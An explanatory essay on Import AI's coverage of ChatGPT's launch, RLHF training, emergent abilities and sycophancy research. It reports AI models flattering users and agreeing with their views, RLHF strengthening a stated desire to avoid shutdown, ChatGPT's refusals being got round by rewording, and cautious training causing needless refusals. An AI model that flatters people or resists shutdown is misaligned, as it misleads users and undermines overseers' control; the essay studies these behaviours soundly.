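# Import AI and the launch of ChatGPT, November to December 2022

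## The newsletter, the chatbot and what each issue said

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about AI research. Its author, Jack Clark, is a former technology journalist and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. On 30 November 2022 a rival company, OpenAI, released the chatbot ChatGPT. It gained a million users within a week and introduced the general public to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Clark sent out one issue two days before the release and another five days after it.

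Clark never reviewed ChatGPT at length. Up to 3 January 2023 he named it only in one news item and in the notes to two short stories, so his opinion of it has to be inferred from those mentions and what he wrote around them. He thought that models could already do more than their makers knew, that assistants trained on human approval tended to flatter their users, and that mass use of such tools would damage shared resources before anyone had rules ready.

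### Clark and his newsletter

Each issue in those weeks had five to seven items, most of them about a new paper, dataset or product. Clark gave each item a headline with a wry line beneath it, summarised the findings and figures, and then usually gave his opinion in a paragraph headed "Why this matters". Every issue ended with Tech Tales, a very short science fiction story, followed by a list of its inspirations. Two of Clark's three mentions of ChatGPT are in those lists. They are good evidence that he was thinking about ChatGPT, but it is hard to infer his opinion of it from them.

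Import AI had a specialised readership. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker biography for a 2022 conference, put it at more than 25,000 people. By 2026, the ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the United Nations telecommunications agency, put it at more than 100,000 a week.

Before he helped found Anthropic, Clark covered distributed systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, then became policy director of OpenAI. On 29 September he testified before a Senate committee as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee and co-chair of the AI Index, which gathers statistics on the field. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), he urged the government to invest in tools for testing AI systems and said he spent a lot of his time at Anthropic trying to evaluate the company's own systems.

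So Clark had a stake in the ChatGPT story. OpenAI was his former employer and a competitor of his new one, Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which Clark co-wrote, described in April how Anthropic had built its own chat assistant. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained the decision by saying that an early release could have pushed other companies into a race without proper safety checks, NDTV reported in February 2026.

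Anthropic gave both accounts after ChatGPT's success, when it had good reason to present its delay as a matter of principle, and we have only the company's word for its motive. The evidence that the model existed is stronger, since the April paper reports that crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter assistants that the team retrained about once a week. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.) Clark had very likely used something like ChatGPT months before the public did.

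### What OpenAI released

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that would let it learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. It had built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. Earlier in launch week, on Monday, it had announced another model in that series, text-davinci-003, which VentureBeat described as reportedly better at complex instructions and longer texts. ChatGPT added training in conversation and a web page that anyone could use.

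OpenAI illustrated the difference with a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, replied that Columbus had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then answered the question hypothetically. OpenAI chose the example itself, but it does show the sort of behaviour the company was aiming for.

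In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged several faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. It could refuse a question, then answer it correctly after a slight rewording. It was wordy, overused stock phrases, and usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request instead of asking. It would also sometimes carry out a harmful instruction or show bias. OpenAI gave three reasons why the false answers were hard to fix. The last stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Finally, training it to copy human answers taught it to respond according to what the human knew, although the right answer depended on the model's own knowledge.

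ChatGPT still gained users quickly. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, counted more than a million sign-ups in five days. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) cites Reuters for 100 million active users by January 2023 and, for comparison, says Instagram took about two and a half months to reach its first million downloads. The comparison is loose because sign-ups, downloads and active users are different measures, but ChatGPT's growth would look unusual by any of them.

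### Training on human preferences

A base model, which is a language model that has had only its first training, continues whatever text it receives. It has learned to predict web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI closed much of that gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answers people preferred in comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's method. OpenAI trained ChatGPT the same way, with small changes in how it collected the data.

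The process begins with demonstrations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts that came mostly from customers of its paid service. The team then trained GPT-3, its large base model from 2020, to imitate the answers to about 13,000 of these prompts. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

In the next step, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them by quality. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so one ranking provides many data points.

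The pairs then serve to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

or, put differently, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 comes to 0.73: the reward model gives A a 73% chance. Scores of 7 and 6 would give exactly the same answer, because only the gap counts, and a gap of 3 would raise the chance to 95%. During training the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the contractor's actual choice. In the example the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor did choose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose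 B, so a surprising choice shifts the scores more than an expected one.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the assistant for drifting away from the version trained on demonstrations, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and an assistant optimised too far against it will give answers that score well but that nobody wants. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to this over-optimisation and to its trainers' preference for long, thorough-looking answers. The assistant can still give false answers after this training because the score estimates what a contractor would prefer, and a contractor can prefer a wrong answer.

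Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

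The judges were largely the contractors whose taste had shaped the model, so the team also tested a separate group who had produced no training data. That group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This only partly answers the concern about bias, since the newcomers came from the same hiring agencies, and the paper describes the method as fitting a model to the preferences of a particular group of people, not to human values at large. The comparison shows that a model's usefulness to ordinary people depended heavily on a kind of training that took little data by the standards of the field, but it does not show that the small model knew more than the big one.

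In Anthropic's version of the recipe, which Clark co-authored, Bai and colleagues skipped the demonstrations. They also collected separate comparisons for harmlessness, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and marked the worse of two replies. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, though training on a mixture of the data largely solved the problem in big models. InstructGPT's developers had not trained for harmlessness in this way, but OpenAI did want ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests. Clark's colleagues had been measuring the balance between refusing and helping since the spring.

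### The five issues

Clark published *Import AI 309* on 14 November, before ChatGPT was released to the public. He led with a study of how image generators exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data, then gave a disappointed review of BLOOM, an open language model that hundreds of researchers had built on a French public supercomputer. The Tech Tale was about a future authority that steers humanity by a secret set of measurements, with bad results for everything the measurements leave out.

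There was no issue the following week. *Import AI 310* came out on 28 November, two days before the launch, so it doesn't mention ChatGPT either. Clark opened it with a list of 137 abilities that had appeared abruptly as language models grew. He also welcomed a scheme for putting live demos beside research papers, saying that in his experience a demo was worth about ten thousand words. He was thinking of researchers explaining their work, but OpenAI was about to show the value of a demo on a much larger scale.

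By Monday 5 December ChatGPT had passed a million users, but the news items in that day's issue, *Import AI 311*, didn't mention it. Clark's main news item was about GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model that a company called Together had trained on scattered computers joined by slow internet links. He thought that this might loosen the hold of the few organisations with giant computing centres. The item mentions InstructGPT as a point of comparison, in a sentence quoted from GPT-JT's developers. ChatGPT appears only at the end of the issue, spelled "chatGPT", among the inspirations for "Reality Authentication", a story about an internet reserved for humans.

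Clark's one news item about ChatGPT appeared in *Import AI 312* on 13 December. He reported that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. The item was second of seven, after a McKinsey survey of business use of AI. Clark left it out of the issue's title, which listed Amazon's stock control, a Chinese competition and personalised media. Elsewhere in the issue he mentioned a discussion in Brussels about the legal liability of AI developers. He listed RLHF, but not ChatGPT, among the inspirations for the closing story, which was about news tailored to each reader.

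Clark then paused the newsletter for three weeks. In *Import AI 313*, published on 3 January, he explained that he had taken time off over Christmas to reflect and set priorities, and that most of the papers in the issue dated from December. He led with a Google model for controlling robots. ChatGPT again appears only after the fiction, in a list of notes to a story about robot therapy, which includes "ChatGPT and other similar models". The first entry in the list is an Anthropic study of, among other things, models' tendency to agree with their users. Clark credits the study to Anthropic but doesn't mention that he co-founded the company.

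Other newsletters led with ChatGPT. *The Batch*, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made it the lead story of its 7 December issue, *ChatGPT Mania, Crypto Fiasco Defunds AI Safety, Alexa Makes Up Stories* (2022), which opened with a letter from Ng about models that are confident and wrong. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where Clark held a fellowship, began its 15 December policy newsletter with an item on ChatGPT's abilities, safeguards and biases.

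Clark gave no reason for not covering ChatGPT. His newsletter dealt mainly with papers, and OpenAI had published a blog post, which may partly explain the omission. But in the same weeks he covered a software release from Apple and a funding round at an arms company, so format can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps he was wary of reviewing a competitor of his own company, Anthropic. He also did not cover the second story in *The Batch*, which reported that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its associates had put $500 million into Anthropic. Or perhaps ChatGPT seemed less new to him than to other people, given what Anthropic had been testing since the spring.

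## The view that models can do more than their makers know

In March 2023, Clark explained in *Import AI 321* (Clark, 2023) that he wrote so little about OpenAI because he used to work there and its releases got so much publicity that he had little to add. He made an exception for GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, because he thought it had a "capability overhang", his term for the gap between what a model can do and what people have found it can do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of GPT-4's abilities, and that the uses people had found so far were "the comparatively dumb ones". He had made the same argument about language models in general in issue 310.

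### The argument from 137 abilities

In that issue Clark based his argument on *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (Wei, 2022), a blog post by a Google researcher. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3, for example, could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion to add numbers of four or five digits.

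Clark reasoned that if abilities appear without warning, large models probably have some that nobody has noticed. Researchers knew about these 137 only because someone had built a test and run models on it, so they could have missed abilities that no one had thought to test for. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think" and that the methods for exploring them were "very juvenile". He expected the undiscovered abilities to include dangerous ones.

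The make-up of the list supports him. Of the 137 entries, 118 came from two large collections of tests, with 67 from BIG-Bench and 51 from MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects such as astronomy and law. Another seven were single tasks from separate papers, and the remaining 12 were prompting strategies that work only on large models. So researchers had found abilities mostly where they had plenty of tests. The total also means less than it seems to, because a single general improvement at answering exam questions could explain dozens of entries. One model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, accounts for 44 of the MMLU entries, and the list counts high school physics, college physics and conceptual physics separately.

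Clark also treats two separate claims as one. Emergence is a difference in ability between a small model and a large one, while overhang is ability that people have missed in a single model. Abilities could appear abruptly as models grow without any going unnoticed, if people tested each model well. The best evidence for overhang on Wei's list is therefore among the prompting strategies. One of them gets GPT-3 to solve maths word problems, without further training, by adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt.

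Clark had used the idea before. In *Import AI 308* he described how Google researchers improved PaLM, a large language model, with its own answers. PaLM reasoned through each question several times, and the researchers trained it further on its high-confidence answers. It then set new records on four of six reasoning benchmarks. Clark took this as a sign that current models were much more powerful than they appeared. The result is decent evidence for that view, because PaLM itself generated the answers it was trained on. But further training changes a model, and it may have made a shaky skill reliable rather than revealed one PaLM already had.

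In the same issue, Clark said that developers were unaware of many of their models' weaknesses as well as their strengths. Linguists had tested the image generator DALL-E 2 on eight features of grammar and found that when asked for a man chasing a dog, it mostly drew a dog chasing a man. Including weaknesses makes the idea more plausible but also harder to refute, because a model can then turn out either better or worse than its makers think.

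### ChatGPT as a case of overhang

ChatGPT ought to be a good test of this view, since OpenAI had added a chat window to a model much like those it already sold. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's developers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. He also admitted that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

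OpenAI had measured the abilities that benchmarks cover, and paying customers had been using them, but the company failed to foresee how much the public would want them. ChatGPT is therefore a clearer example of abilities going unused than of abilities its makers didn't know about.

OpenAI's staff also had a reason to play down what was new. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said the team had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. But the developers' remarks suggest that the extra training mattered. Liam Fedus said the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Schulman said ChatGPT grasped users' intentions more readily. If standard benchmarks barely showed that improvement, they failed to measure something users noticed at once, which is close to Clark's complaint about juvenile methods.

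Clark's remark about demos in issue 310 helps explain the public's reaction. He had found that a demo could make a point in five minutes that would otherwise take an hour or more, and that people remembered it better. ChatGPT let anyone run a demo on their own problem. Each odd request also tested the model in a way that benchmarks might not, and some exposed faults. Agarwal said it was quite easy to write prompts that got round the model's refusals. Leike said OpenAI had known this could happen, but that it was very hard to foresee everything a system would do once the public had it.

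In *Import AI 320*, in March 2023, Clark asked two models for a short story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges. OpenChatKit, a 20-billion-parameter chatbot from Together, the company behind GPT-JT, wrote a passable opening about very angry brass and copper clocks. OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, had not been trained to follow instructions. It produced a string of sentences that contradicted each other about whether the narrator was a clock.

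Clark thought that OPT could have written a much better story "with some fiddling and some additional prompts". He concluded that instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests, makes it trivial to get things out of a model with very little input. The comparison shows that size alone is a poor predictor of what a casual user will get. It can't show that the tuning only released an existing ability, because OpenChatKit had trained on 43 million instructions that included story-writing tasks, and it may have learned some of what Clark thought the tuning had merely revealed. He also tried only one prompt, on two models that differed in more than their tuning.

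Clark also liked to ask models how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. OpenChatKit failed, and he guessed that only larger models could answer it correctly. Later that month, in issue 321, he reported that Alpaca, a model with just 7 billion parameters, had passed on its first attempt. Stanford researchers had made it for about $600 by training one of Meta's LLaMA models on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Clark suspected that Alpaca did well because it imitated a far more expensive model. If so, its training copied an ability rather than uncovering one, but the result still shows that an expert can misjudge how large a model a task requires.

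### The mirage objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) challenged the evidence Clark had started from. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests.

Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the words, parts of words or digits that a model produces one at a time) and that the model gets a mark only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

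P(all ten right) = *p*^10

Models with *p* = 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 score about 11%, 35% and 60%. The same three models make on average 2, 1 and 0.5 token errors per answer. The improvement per token is modest and steady, but the all-or-nothing rule makes the score rise sharply.

Small models fare worst, because at *p* = 0.60 the chance of a perfect answer is about 0.6%. On a test of 100 questions, such a model will more likely than not score zero, and a researcher might then report that it lacks the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

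They checked this by having GPT-3 and its InstructGPT relatives multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As the models got larger, scores jumped when the whole four- or five-digit answer had to be right, but performance improved smoothly when the team instead counted how many corrections the same answers needed. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict rule.

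The team then examined Wei's list, where two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-Bench entries. These were exact match, as in the example above, and multiple choice, which gives a mark of 1 if the model rates the right option most likely and 0 otherwise. The jumps disappeared when the team replaced the multiple-choice mark for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. The team could also create jumps by changing the scoring. A simple image network's errors shrank smoothly, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the team counted only the images with an error below a chosen level.

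This is strong evidence against taking a jump in a graph at face value. It does not cover the whole list, because the team could not run PaLM and Chinchilla, the private models that supplied more than 90 of the 137 entries. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper supports the more cautious position. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

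The experiments most weaken Clark's claim that emergence is "inherently unpredictable", because researchers could have predicted many of these abilities with a finer scoring rule and enough questions. His point about untested abilities still holds, since a better scoring rule can't reveal an ability that nobody tests. The experiments even give that point some support, because they showed that small models could do a little arithmetic where the usual tests had recorded none. The strict rule also sometimes matters more to users, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A model may therefore seem to become useful suddenly even if its underlying skill grew gradually.

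### Emergence and overhang since 2025

Researchers still disagree about emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but that others persist. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point either learn a skill or don't, so the average over many runs can rise gradually even though each run jumps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) applies a stricter definition from the science of complex systems, in which emergence means that a few high-level variables can replace a detailed account of the parts. A jump in a test score would not establish emergence in this sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

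Clark's complaint about testing has held up better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so it had trouble telling levels of ability apart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

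Poor tests can also make a model look too good. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length that OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in messy, real work. A believer in overhang could reply that the companies have yet to learn how to use their models well. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to take a model that fails at real tasks and change only the instructions and tools around it.

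Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that Claude Opus 4.5 became much more useful in late 2025 because Anthropic changed its "harness", the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. This evidence is informal, because it rests on an analyst's judgement rather than a controlled experiment. But it is a purer example of overhang than OpenChatKit, since a harness can bring out an ability without further training.

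The term "capability overhang" has since shifted in meaning. Clark used it for the gap between what models can do and what their makers know about them, which he thought called for better tests. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. Its evidence is that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. The remedy it proposes is for people to use more AI, which OpenAI sells. The success of ChatGPT fits this later meaning better than Clark's.

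### CICERO and persuasion

Issue 310 also covered CICERO, which Meta had deliberately designed to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Meta had trained its small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games. Playing online, CICERO scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

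Clark attributed this mainly to CICERO's ability to reach agreements with other players and convince them to form partnerships, which he found both "a nice thing and a scary thing". Many science fiction stories begin with a machine that outplays people at a hard skill and can persuade them to go along with it, and these stories tend to end badly for the humans. He also thought that building such systems in the open was one of the best ways to find out how serious the danger was.

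The results do not establish that CICERO won by persuasion. Clark noted that it grew out of an earlier Meta system, Diplodocus, that played at an expert level without exchanging any messages. Good strategy alone might account for most of CICERO's ranking. Meta's report that people often preferred to work with CICERO over other humans is more direct evidence of social skill, but players might choose an ally because it plays well, regardless of what it says. A test of persuasion would have to keep the strategy fixed and vary only the messages.

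## The view that assistants trained on approval tell people what they want to hear

CICERO made Clark uneasy about machines that can win people over. He was also uneasy about machines that agree with people too readily, but he expressed this mostly in fiction, in the closing stories of issues 312 and 313. A story can describe a danger without establishing how likely it is or what would cause it. Clark comes closer to making claims in the notes under the stories, and one note cites a study.

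### The two stories

Clark's story in issue 312, "The Personal Times", takes place in 2026. Everyone's news has the same underlying facts, but each reader gets them from a different angle. After a terrorist attack, the passengers on a train are happy, worried or panicked, depending on the news they are used to. They still ask each other "did you hear the news", mostly to work out what type of person they are dealing with. They read this news by choice because it is so compelling. In his notes, Clark asks what happens when AI fits media to individual preferences learned through RLHF.

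"The Universal Confessional Booth", in issue 313, takes place in a locked therapy centre in 2030. The patients talk to a robot until it declares them "back in distribution", meaning statistically similar to everyone else. Clark's listed inspirations include ChatGPT and the tendency of RLHF-trained models to take "extreme sycophantic positions". A sycophantic model tends to give the answer its user seems to favour.

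The robot, though, tells patients when they are getting worse instead of flattering them, and it asks so many questions that it catches anyone who is pretending. It also pushes everyone towards one norm, while the personalised news drives people apart. Clark mentions RLHF in the notes to both stories, but because they are fiction, he didn't have to say which effect he expected.

### Reality collapse and "correct" biases

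The notes to "The Personal Times" also mention "Reality Collapse", Clark's term for the loss of a shared picture of the world as AI makes media to each person's taste. Clark had introduced the term in *Import AI 304* in October 2022, while reviewing Make-A-Video, a Meta system that turns written descriptions into short videos. He expected people to generate their own text, video and music and to live in fantasies as specific as they liked. The downside would be that everyone "loses a further grip on any sense of a shared reality".

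In Clark's October version, people chose their own fantasies, but by December he imagined a system that learned what they liked and adjusted the news for them. The later version is more worrying because someone who chooses a fantasy knows that it is one. Unlike the October version, it also depends on a specific claim about RLHF.

In issue 309, writing about image generators, Clark had predicted a split along political lines. He argued that these models exaggerate stereotypes because they imitate their training data but are too small to learn it in full. OpenAI had tried to correct this in DALL-E by adding gender and demographic terms to users' prompts, but the researchers he was reporting on found such fixes fragile. Clark foresaw "endless political battles" over which biases were "correct", and he expected companies to "shapeshift" a single model to suit each market. His forecast attributed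 the bias to the training data, not to human approval.

### The study Clark cited

The study in Clark's notes is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). He did not mention that he co-authored it.

Writing tests by hand is slow, so the team had language models write them. In the simplest version, a model produced statements that a person with a given trait would agree or disagree with, and a second model filtered out the poor ones. The team made 154 sets of questions, and crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels marking which answer showed the trait.

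To measure sycophancy, the team had a model write short biographies of imaginary users that revealed the users' views, then put each biography before a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. One question was whether most recent research on open-ended text generation was on the wrong track. The user never asked the model to agree, and a model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about half the time.

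Larger models agreed with the user more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and research questions. Models trained without RLHF were about as sycophantic as those trained with it, and 1,000 steps of RLHF changed the rate by less than 5%. The team suggested that models learn sycophancy from internet text, where people often talk to others who share their views. RLHF did not remove this tendency, and the reward model favored it to some extent.

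Other behaviours did get worse with RLHF. The models expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

Clark's note correctly describes the RLHF-trained models as sycophantic. But it implies that RLHF made them so, while his own paper found that base models were sycophantic too. He may have confused the sycophancy result with another, that RLHF made some of the models' political views more extreme. His argument in issue 309, that models exaggerate what is in their data, would have explained the sycophancy better.

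*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, summarises the study as showing that models were more likely to create echo chambers. That goes further than the test, which showed that a model would repeat an opinion. The test had no human users, so it did not measure how hearing an opinion repeated affects a person.

The tests are still in use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran them on GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed with the user between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, depending on the subject. When they instructed the model to put accuracy before agreement, the rate on the language-research questions fell from 71.7% to 54.8%.

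### Where the habit comes from

Other researchers have not always found sycophancy in base models. When the blogger nostalgebraist reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models in 2023, the original GPT-3 matched the user's view only 54 to 57% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. Only some of the later models, which were trained to follow instructions, clearly agreed with users. Google's large PaLM base models were sycophantic, however, and instruction tuning made them more so.

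Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's confidence. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 3 units of log-odds, or about 20 to 1. If the user suggests the wrong answer and this takes away 1 unit, the model still prefers the right answer by about 7 to 1. A model that started only half a unit ahead would switch. The user influenced both models equally, but counting changed answers would make only the second look sycophantic.

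The team measured influence and confidence separately in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when a user objected in conversation without offering a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

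Two of those versions had been trained only to imitate model answers, not on preferences. They also gave in more than their base models did, so training on human approval can't be the only cause. All the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions mostly had factual answers, so the experiment does not settle what happened with opinions in Anthropic's much larger model.

Human approval can still make the problem worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. In the simplest case, a user states something false, and every answer that agrees scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects the user. An idealised form of RLHF then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

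new odds = old odds × e^(β*d*)

where β is how hard the training pushes for a high score. Take a base model that agrees with the false statement 30% of the time, with β and *d* both equal to 1. Its odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 1.16, and it now agrees 54% of the time. If raters prefer corrections by the same margin, *d* is −1 and the rate falls to 14%. A base model that never agreed would not start to.

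Training on approval can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters reward. Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to the ratings and derive a penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and the models trained with them shifted towards agreement.

The way researchers collect ratings may be part of the problem. In one experiment for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers to 266 common misconceptions and were told not to check facts elsewhere. A rater who shares a misconception can then easily prefer the answer that confirms it. Letting raters look things up would address this without abandoning human feedback.

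But better factual knowledge does not fully prevent sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes models that almost always rejected absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user gave no opinion. The same models tended to accept the sums when the user claimed to agree with them.

Clark's stories leave out what human feedback had achieved. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, and ChatGPT corrected the false premise in the Columbus question. Training on approval had made assistants more willing to contradict people in at least some cases.

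### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI changed the balance of rewards for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the update had made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

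In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

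User approval also misled OpenAI when the company decided to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

This incident is the best evidence for Clark's view, because it involved a real product and OpenAI itself named user approval as a likely cause. It also supports the other side, because OpenAI said a different reward had been restraining the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Clark had written about this kind of failure in issue 309, in a story based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

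### What flattering assistants do to people

Researchers have since tested the effect on users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People also trusted the sycophantic models more. The study measured intentions after a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether participants later apologised.

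Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

The strongest evidence against Clark's fear comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22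 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that it would push those choices further apart.

The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things people had not considered. On questions with right answers, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. A more sycophantic version lost much of the benefit but still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann had a comparison group without AI. The two findings are compatible because a flattering chatbot can be worse than a frank one but better than none. People may also be more open to counterarguments about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend.

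The studies seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over a neutral and a challenging one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Compared with the ordinary version, Naveed and Fain's users rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect and satisfaction, and the flattering versions no higher. This suggests that people may like agreement only up to roughly the level ordinary assistants already provide, which could explain the conflicting results.

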